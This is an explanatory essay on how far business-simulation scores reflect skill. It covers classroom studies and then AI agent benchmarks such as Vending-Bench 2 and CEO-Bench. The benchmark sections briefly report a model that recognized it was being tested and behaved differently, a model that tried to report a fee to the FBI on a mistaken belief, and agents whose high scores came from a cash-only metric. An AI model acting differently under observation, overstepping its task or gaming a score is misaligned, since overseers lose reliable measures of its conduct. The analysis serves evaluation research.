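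Goosen's result is consistent with the random-strategy result. A random company changes direction every period and may combine a low price with heavy advertising. A simple strategy avoids both problems without requiring any thought. A test of skill therefore needs at least two null strategies: random decisions, and a plain rule such as keeping the price at a fixed markup and making as many units as the company sold last period. An AI agent that beats random decisions but loses to the plain rule has not shown that its reasoning adds anything.

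Goosen blames the design of the games for much of this. Players cannot see the formulas that turn their decisions into sales, so even careful analysis may not tell them whether to raise or lower a price, or when to stop. Many games also automatically lend money to companies that run out of it, which protects players from some of their mistakes. Goosen concludes that luck is "extremely important" in achieving good results.

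### Why early leaders stay ahead

Alan Patz has argued repeatedly that teams that start a business simulation badly don't catch up, as they should be able to if players learned a lot during the game. In *Overall Dominance in Total Enterprise Simulation Performance* (Patz, 1999), he studied 53 student teams in six industries of The Business Strategy Game, comparing the scores of teams that finished well and teams that finished badly over seven simulated years. The eventual winners had been ahead throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the six industries.

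In *One More Time*, Patz (2000) then reported the same pattern for 420 students in ten industries, this time with a significant difference in nine. This sample may include the smaller one, since both studies ran two industries per semester in the same game, and industry 6 was the clearest exception in both. In a later paper, *Total Enterprise Simulation Winners and Losers*, Patz refers to thirty industry studies with this result and calls it a "built-in bias" of total enterprise simulations. Two other experienced researchers, Jerry Gosenpud and John Washbush, told him they had never observed it in their own simulations.

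Part of the disagreement may come from Patz's method. He grouped teams by where they finished, then compared their scores over the whole game. His test detects whether the groups differed on average across the seven years, which can happen without an early lead. In industry 10, the pattern did not appear until year 6, but the result was still significant because the bottom teams had been getting steadily worse. A more informative test would sort the teams by their position after the second year and count how many of the leaders went on to win.

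The scoring creates a further problem. Patz ranked teams on cumulative results, so a good first year still counted in the seventh. Suppose that every year's result were pure luck, with the same spread each year and no connection between years. The correlation between a team's running total after *k* years and its final total after *n* years would then be

*r* = √(*k*/*n*)

because the final total already contains the running total. After one year out of seven the correlation is 0.38, and after three years it is 0.65. Even in a game with no skill in it at all, the eventual winners would usually have been ahead by the middle. The Business Strategy Game's score is more complicated than a simple sum, since it compares each team with the leader on six measures such as stock value and return on equity, but the same effect should appear.

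An early lead can also help a company earn more later. Suppose two equally skilled teams each start with $100,000 and reinvest everything. In the first round, one happens to guess demand correctly and earns 30%, while the other guesses wrong and loses 10%. After that, both earn their usual 10% a round.

| | Lucky team | Unlucky team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | $130,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
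| After round 4 | $173,000 | $119,800 | $53,200 |
| After round 8 | $253,300 | $175,400 | $77,900 |

The gap almost doubles although neither team played better than the other after the first round. To draw level by round 8, the unlucky team would have to be much better than its rival, earning about 16% in each of the remaining seven rounds while the rival earned 10%.

The gap can grow faster in real games, because a larger company that can also afford a more efficient factory or a better-known brand will earn a higher rate of return as well. If the leader earned 12% a round and the other team earned 8%, the final gap would be about $133,000. Goosen knew of no feature in these games that helps trailing teams recover, and thought copying the leader was their only way to catch up.

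The best teams may lead early simply because they are more skilled. Skill, cumulative scoring and compounding would all produce the pattern that Patz found, and watching a single game from start to finish cannot separate their effects. To separate them, a researcher has to remove the lead and have the teams play again.

### Luck against skill

Wellington and Faria had teams play LAPTOP again against new rivals. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.44, but it should have been close to zero if the first round had been all luck.

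Suppose a team's result in each round has a stable part and a chance part that is new each time. The correlation between rounds is then the stable part's share of the variance, which is 44%, and luck accounts for the other 56%. Squaring the correlation gives about 20%, which measures how well one round predicts the next when luck affects both. For two teams picked at random, the one that ranked higher in the first round would do so again about 65% of the time.

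Averaging results over repeated games quickly reduces the share due to luck. The average of *k* separate games would have a reliability of 0.44*k* / (1 + 0.44(*k* − 1)), or 0.61 for two games and 0.80 for five. Playing one longer game doesn't have the same effect, because a lucky opening still affects the rest of the game.

*Field testing two simulation games* describes a similar experiment by other researchers, who also found significantly consistent performance in two games from a college business course. Together, these results are good evidence that scores in these games are not just noise.

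It is less clear what the stable part consists of. Wellington and Faria compared students whose teams finished first or second in both rounds with those whose teams finished fifth or sixth in both. The two groups had similar grade averages and equally close-knit teams. The successful students spent more time on their decisions and, by the end, were better at reaching the targets they had set themselves. Effort may therefore explain some of the consistency, but winning may also have made students keener to spend time on the game.

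Familiarity with LAPTOP might also explain the consistency, since most of it disappears when students switch to a different game. The study that followed 189 students from one marketing game to another found a correlation of 0.135, and the interval around it, from about 0 to 0.27, is well below 0.44. The earlier figure of 0.058 comes from *Consistency in Simulation Performance Over Time and Across Simulation Games* (Wellington, Faria and Whiteley, 1997), which had only 27 students, each running a company alone, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.43.

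Business students have beaten random decisions, and they tend to win again when they meet new opponents. Good chess players do the same at chess, but nobody takes this as proof that they can run a company. Only the comparison with managers tests for management in particular, because it uses people who have practiced it outside the game. So far, the clearest evidence of that kind is that 28 business owners outperformed psychology students half their age.

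## Classroom tests: does a high score show understanding?

Most teachers who use business games base part of the grade on how well a student's company does. *Simulation Performance and Learning Revisited* (Washbush and Gosenpud, 1994) cites a survey in which 93% of 146 teachers did so. This makes sense if students with successful companies also understand business better. Wellington and Faria's marketing exam showed no such link, but it may have tested knowledge that players did not need. Other researchers have therefore written tests about the game itself.

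### Exams before and after play

John Washbush and Jerry Gosenpud (who later published as Jerry Gosen) ran 11 studies over eight years. Their students played Micromatic, a total enterprise simulation, usually in small teams. Before the game, each student took an exam on problems from it, such as calculating costs, analyzing cash flow and matching factory capacity to marketing plans. At the end of the semester, they took another exam with similar questions. The researchers measured learning as the rise in a student's percentage score and compared it with the results of the student's simulated company.

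The first study, *The Relationship Between Total Enterprise Simulation Performance and Learning* (Washbush and Gosenpud, 1993), found that students learned, but those whose companies performed better did not learn more. The two classes in the 1994 paper each gained about 14.5 percentage points on average. In one class, students whose teams finished near the bottom gained 17.7 points, while those near the top gained 11.5 (*p* = 0.043). In the other, the gains were 15.3 and 12.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first result is also fragile, because it was no longer significant when Washbush and Gosenpud divided the same class into top, middle and bottom groups.

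Gosenpud and Washbush (1996), in *Correlates of Learning in Simulations*, asked 46 students at three points in the game how much they were struggling, and for the third time found no relationship with learning. They had suspected that students learn most when they have to struggle, since teams far ahead can coast and teams far behind may give up. In one industry, two teams sank to the bottom early and stayed there, and their members had the lowest average gains in that industry. Across the study, though, learning had a correlation of only 0.12 with the company's final result. Washbush and Gosen (2001), in *An Exploration of Game-Derived Learning in Total Enterprise Simulations*, likewise conclude from the series that students learned from playing, but how much they learned did not vary with how well their companies did.

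A single study of this kind could easily miss a real relationship, because the difference between two exam scores contains the errors of both. The 1996 paper gives the exams a reliability of 0.65 to 0.70. Figures from a later study imply that students' first and last scores correlated at about 0.4. The reliability of the gain is then roughly

(0.675 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.46

If the game score had a reliability of 0.44, as in the LAPTOP experiment, a true correlation of 0.5 between learning and success would appear as only about 0.22. A study of 46 students would detect a correlation of that size about a third of the time. Still, 11 studies should have produced a run of small positive correlations, and they do not seem to have done so.

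### Learning during play and knowledge at the start

Even a perfect measure of learning would be a poor measure of competence. Suppose one student scores 75 on the first exam and 80 on the last, while another improves from 45 to 62. The second student learned more than three times as much, but the first still understands the business better and will probably run the more profitable company. In a class of such students, learning and profit would be negatively correlated even if profit were a good measure of understanding.

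In *Total Enterprise Simulation Learning Compared to Traditional Learning*, Washbush and Gosen (2002) tested each of three classes at the start of the course, after the theory and case studies, and again after the game.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at the start | 54 | 51 | 49 |
| Average score before the game | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| Average score after the game | 67 | 65 | 63 |
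| Correlation of company results with learning before the game | −0.24 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Correlation of company results with learning during the game | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

How much students learned during the game had almost no correlation with their success in it. The only significant correlation in the table, 0.39, is between success in the game and what students in the second class had learned before they started playing.

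The published averages, variances and test statistics also show that students who started lower tended to gain more. The correlation between a student's first score and total gain was −0.62, −0.76 and −0.72 in the three classes, so a large gain is often just a sign of a low starting score. Part of this is luck, since a student who has a bad day on the first exam will usually do better on the last.

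Comparing profit with what students know is a better test of whether profit measures competence than comparing it with how much they have learned. Washbush (2003), in *Simulation Performance and Forecast Accuracy*, gave five classes an exam on Micromatic before play began. The exam scores' correlations with company results were 0.16, 0.42, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.17. Only the 0.42 was significant, and Washbush saw no consistent relationship. But all five are positive, and their average, weighted by class size, is about 0.23. This is weaker evidence than 153 students suggests, because teammates share a result and there were only 40 companies. Team play would also weaken the correlation.

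The series therefore gives good reason not to grade students' learning by their profit. It is much weaker evidence against using profit to measure competence, because the pre-game exam scores suggest that students who understood the game did slightly better at it.

Anderson and Lawton (1990), in *The Relationship Between Financial Performance and Other Measures of Learning*, also compared profit with knowledge, with less encouraging results. Their 40 students ran ten Micromatic companies and completed quizzes, exercises, sales forecasts, annual plans, an exam on business scenarios and a final written analysis of their company's performance. Only the annual plans were related to financial results. With ten companies, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could have missed all but the strongest relationships. Even with the same ten companies, though, the written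 analysis was significantly related to the other measures in nine of 15 comparisons. Teams whose leaders did well on the quizzes and exercises tended to write better analyses but did not make more money.

### Later studies that found a relationship

Two later studies found that successful players did understand more. In *Individual and Organizational Learning in a Top Management Game* (2009), Wolfe and Deloach studied 84 students running 14 companies in two industries of The Global Business Game. After two rounds and again right after the game, students filled in a 30-item questionnaire on how well a team noticed threats and opportunities, gathered knowledge and turned it into decisions. Teams' final questionnaire scores correlated with company performance at 0.89 in one industry and 0.83 in the other. The improvement in their scores correlated with performance at 0.65 and 0.93.

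These correlations are far stronger than any in the exam studies, probably because students were rating their own teams and already knew who had won. Members of a winning team would be likely to conclude that it had gathered information well. The industries also had only eight and six companies, so even correlations this high are imprecise. Wolfe and Deloach found that only 25 of the 84 individual students had improved significantly at gathering knowledge, and hardly any had improved on the other two scales.

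The other study avoids some of these problems. Gosenpud and Washbush (2010), in *The Relationship Between Learning and Performance in a Total Enterprise Simulation*, had students each run a Micromatic company alone and write a paper explaining why they had done well or badly. One of the researchers, who did not know the class, covered up any mention of results and rated 28 papers for focus, strategy and depth of analysis. The correlation between the ratings and game performance was 0.39 (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.66). The rater could still have guessed from other clues who had won, and a second rater might have scored the papers differently.

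In this small group, a low game grade was better evidence of poor understanding than a high one was of good understanding. Eight of the ten players with the lowest game grades wrote papers rated 2 or below out of 10, while only five of the ten with the highest grades wrote papers rated 5 or above.

Luck cannot explain why these studies disagree with the earlier ones, since it plays a part in all the games they used. Another explanation is that students who are winning don't try hard on exams because their grade is already safe, while those who are losing study harder. Effort probably matters. The exam counted for 10% of the grade in the 1994 study and 5% in the 1996 study, where the average gain was only 2 points. But in the 2010 study, the paper counted for less if a student's game grade was higher, so the winners had less reason to work on it. They still tended to write better papers.

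The choice of measure also explains part of the conflict. The Wisconsin exams measured gains, while the 2010 papers measured understanding at the end, regardless of how the student had acquired it. Playing alone also gave each student a separate game score. A correlation of 0.39 from 28 students is compatible with the 0.23 that Washbush found using exams given before play. Wolfe and Deloach's results still don't fit, most likely because students knew who had won.

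### Scoring forecasts instead of profit

Richard Teach, who taught at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Profits* (1987) that the problem was profit itself. He pointed out that ranking companies by profit is fair only if they all start with the same assets and opportunities, which never happens in real industries. Profit also depends on competitors' mistakes, encourages end-play and does not measure each team member's contribution. He proposed scoring players on their forecasts instead. Every team has to predict its sales, costs, stock and cash to plan, so a teacher only needs to collect those predictions and compare them with the results.

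Suppose two teams run lamp companies. One inherits an old factory where each lamp costs $16 to make, and the other has a modern factory where each costs $10. Each team makes as many lamps as it expects to sell, and unsold lamps are worthless.

| | Old factory | Modern factory |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $22 | $20 |
| Advertising | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Sales forecast and lamps made | 6,200 | 13,000 |
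| Lamps sold | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Profit | $12,800 | $30,000 |
| Error in sales forecast | 3% | 30% |
| Profit with a perfect forecast | $16,000 | $60,000 |

The team with the modern factory made much more profit, although its bad forecast cost it half of what it could have earned. The other team overestimated sales by 3% and earned 80% of what was possible with its factory, price and advertising. With the modern factory, its rival's price and advertising, and the same 3% error, this second team would have earned about $57,000.

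A forecasting score shows whether the team knew what would happen at $22, not whether $22 was a good price. The score also depends on which forecast the teacher uses. The team with the old factory expected a profit of $17,200 and was wrong by 34%, because a small error in a sales forecast causes a large error in the profit forecast when margins are thin. A team could also guarantee an accurate sales forecast by making only 1,000 lamps, fewer than it could sell, and predicting sales of 1,000. Washbush and Gosen prevented this by comparing forecasts with total demand, including the sales a company lost by running out of stock.

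### Do better forecasters earn more?

Teach (1989), in *Using Forecasting Accuracy as a Measure of Success in Business Simulations*, tested the idea with 29 teams in six competitions of a soft-drink marketing game. In each of 12 rounds, a team made eight forecasts of market shares, total sales of each flavor, cash flow and profit. Accuracy counted toward the grade, but profit did not. In five of the six competitions, the team with the smallest forecast errors, weighted toward recent rounds, also made the most money. Chance alone would produce this result in one or two competitions.

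Some of this agreement may come from the formula. Teach divided each error by the actual result, so if two companies misjudge their profit by the same amount, the more profitable one gets the better score. He found that brands with small market shares had no larger errors than the others, which suggests that the effect was minor for market-share forecasts, but it could still have influenced the scores for profit and cash flow forecasts.

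Joseph Wolfe tested the proposal in 1993 and found little support for it. Forecasts generally improved as the game went on, but companies with more accurate forecasts did not consistently earn higher profits. *Another Look at the Use of Forecasting Accuracy* (de Souza, Bernard and Cannon, 2010) adds that the less successful companies in Wolfe's study made more accurate forecasts than the successful ones. The paper suggests that good players may have relied on intuition and treated the forecasts as a chore.

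Later results are mixed but mostly favorable. In Washbush's five classes, the correlations between forecasting accuracy and company results were 0.70, 0.04, −0.15, 0.69 and 0.63. He reports three of these as significant, but he seems to have counted each student separately, even though teammates shared the same forecasts and results. If each company is counted once, only the first correlation is significant. The average across the five classes is still about 0.44, roughly twice the correlation for knowledge before play.

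Teach (2007), in *Forecasting Accuracy and Learning*, studied 18 companies over eight rounds of Capstone, a total enterprise simulation in which each student managed one product. For the product whose results he reports, errors in forecasting unit margin, sales and market share explained about 40% of the variance in its contribution to profit and overhead. That may overstate the link, because the market was growing while students were learning to forecast. Both trends would make accurate forecasts coincide with high earnings, even if the better forecasters in any given round earned no more than the others. One team also stopped trying near the end and its forecasts became much worse, so effort could explain part of the link.

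De Souza and colleagues found a similar figure, 41%, for 32 student companies in Brazil. But they used 20 forecast errors to explain performance, and that many predictors would explain some of the variance by chance alone. If they treated each company's five rounds as separate observations, as their significance level suggests, the usual adjustment for the number of predictors lowers the figure to about 32%. Forecasts of company-wide results such as profit and share value were more closely related to performance than forecasts about marketing, staff or finance.

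All these studies judge forecasting accuracy by whether it correlates with profit, the measure that Teach wanted to replace. If the two agreed perfectly, a forecasting score would add nothing in an ordinary game. Teach's proposal is most useful where companies start unequal, as in the lamp example. A good test would give the same teams strong and weak companies in turn to see whether their accuracy stayed the same. Washbush also objects that managing involves much more than forecasting, including finding problems and taking responsibility for results.

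### What an AI agent's forecasts could show

Before each decision takes effect, an evaluator could ask an AI agent running a simulated shop to record a forecast of its sales and its cash balance a week later. These forecasts would make the final balance easier to interpret. High profits with poor forecasts could come from luck or from a fixed rule like the ones Goosen tested. Losses with accurate forecasts might mean that the shop had a bad start, or that the agent foresaw the losses but failed to prevent them. If an agent's cash forecasts suddenly became much worse halfway through a run, it may have lost track of its orders or bills.

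Accuracy, like profit, should be compared with the result of a null strategy. In a steady market, a forecaster can be very accurate by predicting that next week's sales will equal this week's, without understanding customers at all. De Souza and colleagues raise the same concern about students, who may extend past results without working out what their decisions will do.

Simulators offer a way around this problem that isn't available in real businesses. The evaluator can ask the agent what would happen to sales if it raised the price by 10%, then run a copy of the simulation with the higher price and check the answer. An agent that correctly predicts the effects of several price changes probably understands how its market responds to price, at least in that simulator.

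Teach noted that drastic changes make results harder to forecast, and he welcomed this as a way to stop end-play. But if forecast accuracy counts toward its score, an agent could also do better by never trying a new product or price. Recording the forecasts without counting them would remove that incentive.

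## Benchmark runs: AI agents managing simulated firms

Someone testing an AI agent can rerun the same simulated company as often as the budget allows, keep every message the agent wrote, and compare dozens of models under the same rules. Separating skill from luck should therefore be easier in an AI benchmark than in a classroom. But evaluators have run each model only a few times, so many of the rankings are uncertain.

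### A simulated year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its instructions state that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts.

The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and e-mails them to ask for prices. New e-mail arrives overnight, so each round of negotiation takes at least a day. The goods it orders go to a storage space, and the agent has to move them into the machine, set prices and collect customers' cash. Card payments reach the account automatically. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The agent owes a fee of $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

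A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 per simulated day. The agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders, which it needs to keep track of orders, bills and promises over that many steps.

An agent that does nothing scores $0. The daily fee uses up its $500 in 250 days, and it loses the machine soon afterwards.

Much of the difficulty comes from suppliers. Some quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after attracting a buyer, and even honest ones try to charge as much as they can. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at low prices by bargaining persistently or looking for better suppliers.

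Wholesale prices affect the profit on every sale. An agent that buys a can of soda for $1.00 and sells it for $2.50 earns $1.50. If it pays 40% more for the can, it earns $1.10, which is 27% less.

Backlund and Petersson's original Vending-Bench from 2025 was simpler, and the models of the time often failed at it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, about $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with less than the $500 it started with. Every model had runs that went off course. Some models misread a delivery date and tried to stock goods that had not arrived, or forgot their orders, and they rarely recovered. In one run, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so lack of memory is not an obvious explanation.

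The human baseline for that version was one person playing once for about five hours. This player finished with $844, more than most models averaged, but a single run is not enough to establish how well people play in general.

Vending-Bench 2 also changed the scoring to count only money in the bank, whereas the original included unsold stock in net worth. This makes the goal clearer but encourages end-play. Soda left in storage on the last day adds nothing to the score, so the agent should stop reordering some time before the end, although a real business would need that stock the next morning.

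### The leaderboard in late 2026

By September 2026, the leaderboard listed 63 models, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first. Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models, which had each played six times. A Chinese news item from November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth.

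The table shows selected scores, with the ± for models that were in the top ten in September. It leaves out five models that ranked above Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

| Model | Average final balance | ± |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | |
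| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $1,346 |

A newer model does not always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422.

Claude Fable 5.2's result is hard to interpret because the model recognized that it was being tested. 新智元 reports that it recalled the benchmark's paper, including that every product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed and treated customer complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason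 for the low score. A model that behaves differently because it recognizes a test may earn more or less in a real business than its score suggests.

The score also leaves out the cost of running the model, which an economically autonomous agent would have to pay. Andon Labs puts this cost at $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting it from each model's profits leaves about $14,200 for Astra and $13,800 for Sol, and reduces Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380. This comparison treats simulated dollars as real ones.

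### Which ranks the runs can separate

The ± on the leaderboard is probably a standard error, which estimates how far the average of five runs typically falls from the average of very many runs. Andon Labs labels the error bars that way on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, its test of spatial reasoning. If the ± is instead the standard deviation of the five runs, the averages are about 2.2 times (the square root of 5) as precise, and more of the differences between them are too large to attribute to chance.

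For each reading, the table shows the probability that chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those between some of the leading models in September.

| Comparison | Gap | *p* if ± is a standard error | *p* if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | $4,333 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 | $4,578 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | $245 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
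| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,317 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

On the more likely reading, no two adjacent models in the top ten had significantly different results. Astra's results differed significantly from those of Claude Opus 4.7 in third place, but not from those of Claude Opus 5 in second, because Opus 5's results varied so much from run to run. On the more generous reading, Astra and Claude Opus 5 are the only adjacent models whose results differed significantly. Gemini 4 Carbon's $970 lead over Astra is too small to be significant on either reading.

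With a typical standard error of about $1,200, two models' averages would need to be roughly $4,000 apart to be distinguishable with five runs each. The models in places two to ten span less than that. If the ± is a standard error, chance accounts for nearly 90% of the variance between those nine averages, and their ranking has a reliability of about 0.12. If the ± is a standard deviation, the reliability is about 0.8. The LAPTOP marketing game, by comparison, had a reliability of 0.44 with students. Andon Labs could show which reading is correct by publishing the final balance of every run.

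The leaderboard as a whole is much more reliable than this, because weak models do far worse. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, barely more than an agent that does nothing. Five runs are plenty to distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra, but few people choosing a model need that comparison.

Andon Labs also has a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run machines at the same location. In four games between the September models, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. GPT-6 Sol came first both alone and against rivals. The order of the other two reversed from the solo runs, but they were only $164 apart in the arena. Like the results of the students who played LAPTOP again against new opponents, these results are evidence of skill at only one game.

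### Running a software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company holds after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

This benchmark is closer to a total enterprise simulation than a vending machine benchmark is. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and customer support, rents server capacity and negotiates with large customers. It does this by writing programs, and it has 34 tools and a company database of 19 tables to work with. At the start of each simulated week, the system clears the agent's working memory except for its instructions and a file of its own notes.

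The simulator contains 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a minimum quality they will accept at a given price, and subscribes if the product exceeds it. The agent never sees these minimums and has to infer them from sales, cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. Competitors keep raising what customers expect, and take longer to match improvements aimed at one group than general improvements.

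Development spending has diminishing returns. The daily improvement in quality for a chosen group is proportional to

log(1 + *x* / 5,000)

where *x* is the number of dollars spent per day. Raising spending from $5,000 to $15,000 a day doubles the improvement, because log 4 is twice log 2. The money leaves the account immediately, while the extra subscriptions arrive later, so an agent can go bankrupt while following a plan that would eventually have worked.

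Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows some of the results.

| | Bankrupt runs (of 3) | Cash in best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | $70,620 | 414 |
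| GLM 5.2 | 2 | $54,327 | 377 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 | 401 |
| Rule-based strategy | | $15,756,408 | 500 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with, and each of them went bankrupt at least once. Another four models went bankrupt in every run.

Ranking models by their best run rewards risky play. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run was almost as good as Claude Fable 5's, but its other two companies failed at around day 190. With those two runs counted as zero, it averaged $3.8 million in cash, compared with at least $4.2 million for Claude Fable 5 and no more than $1.6 million for Claude Opus 4.8. The top three would therefore be in the same order if ranked by average cash, but an investor choosing a manager would still want to know about the two failures.

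The three runs also share one random seed, the number that fixes a simulator's chance events, so the results show only how consistently each model handles one market. A model whose usual decisions happen to suit that market would look better than it is.

Two models had high cash balances on day 500 but no working business left. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly and then wound the business down, reaching zero customers by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers about halfway through. Both scored well because the benchmark counts only cash. Of the three models, only Claude Fable 5 still had a substantial customer base in the final week.

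Chen and colleagues also collected forecasts, much as Richard Teach proposed for students. Every simulated week, the agent had to predict its cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, three models that went bankrupt in every run. The two Claude models also spent more of their advertising budget on the channel that worked best for each customer group. These results suggest that the successful models understood the company better, but two strong models would probably differ from three of the weakest on almost any measure.

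When Chen and colleagues shortened the game to 50 days, no model they tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that models are also weak at pursuing short-term goals. But Claude Fable 5's best full-length run had fallen to about $626,000 by day 30 before it grew to $12.6 million, so 50 days may be too short for most investments to pay off.

The other experiment changed the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than in the simple harness built for the benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day in those tools. CEO-Bench scores therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

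### A startup with dishonest clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also has agents run a startup. The agent starts with $200,000 and, over a simulated year, manages employees and chooses which contracts to accept, while its payroll grows and some clients try to cheat it.

Only three of the 12 models tested, with three seeds each, consistently finished with more than the starting capital. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, $1.27 million. GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost an eleventh as much to run. With only three runs per model, the 5% difference is very weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is better.

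When older messages drop out of the agent's working memory, only its notes remain, and how much a model used its notes was the best predictor of success. Failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. The final balance doesn't show whether an agent's problem was memory or judgment.

### What the baselines are worth

A dollar score on Vending-Bench 2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the usual one is $63,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes this figure to Andon Labs. It concludes that even the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance.

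But the figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, and no person earned it by playing the game. GPT-6 Astra makes about a quarter of that amount. We can't tell from the estimate whether experienced shopkeepers would make more or less than Astra. To find out, someone would have to give people the same e-mails, tools and simulated year.

Andon Labs also fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record on release, and finds that the top score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, a model would reach $63,000 nearly five years after September 2026. The line fits very well (R² = 0.95), partly because records can only go up. It does not show whether the next improvement will come from better bargaining, better planning or something else that may not continue at the same pace.

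CEO-Bench has a baseline that actually played the game. It is a fixed set of rules with no AI model making the decisions:

1. Charge $12, $25 and $55 for the three subscription plans and never change the prices.
2. Spend $6,000 a day on improving the product for one customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it.
3. Stop this spending if cash falls to $100,000.
4. Each week, adjust server capacity to recent use.

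These rules made $15.8 million, more than any model. Some of Goosen's fixed strategies likewise beat most teams in student games, but this result does not show that a simple plan beats the best AI agents, because the comparison is unfair to the models. The rules place advertisements using the simulator's own table of which channels work best, which is hidden from the agents. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the rules in the same market that the models played in, and reported the best one. Each model had three attempts and could not carry lessons from one to the next.

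Given the baseline's advantages, Claude Fable 5's best run did well to reach 80% of it. A fairer test would choose the rules using other random seeds, remove access to the hidden table, and run both the rules and the models in new markets. It would also help to know how a typical version among the 24 performed.

Doing nothing might be a more revealing baseline. A company that spent nothing on development, advertising or support would pay only for its servers. Late in its best run, Claude Fable 5 calculated that capacity for about 7,000 customers cost $9,310 a week. At that price, an idle company would have about $335,000 left after 500 days, more than 12 of the 16 models had at the end of their best runs. With cheaper capacity, it would have more. Chen and colleagues do not report such a run, but the estimate suggests that most of the models would have done better by doing nothing.

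At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about $2.2 billion. They add up the revenue from keeping all 26 customer groups at the highest prices those groups would accept, subtract the costs, and multiply the result by 0.49 to allow for delays and lost customers:

($6,690 million + $1 million − $2,165 million) × 0.49 ≈ $2,200 million

They present this as a rough guide to how much room for improvement is left, but it is very rough. The plan behind it starts all ten levels of research project on the first day, for a total of $9.2 million, when the company has only $1 million. An agent that tried to follow it would go bankrupt immediately. The true maximum may be far above $15.8 million, but nobody has shown a strategy that gets there.

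The gap between a model and its baseline therefore means something different in each benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's 25% in Vending-Bench 2 is relative to a calculated baseline, while Claude Fable 5's 80% in CEO-Bench is relative to a rule-based baseline that had inside information. Neither percentage measures how close AI agents are to human managers.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

If these benchmarks measure a general ability to run a business, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on another. Published scores for five models allow a comparison between Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench. Four of the Vending-Bench 2 scores come from the September leaderboard, and the fifth, for Claude Fable 5, comes from Chen and colleagues.

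| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | Rank | CEO-Bench, best run | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 1 | $70,620 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 2 | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | 3 | $54,327 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 4 | $33,260 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about $5,700 | 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |

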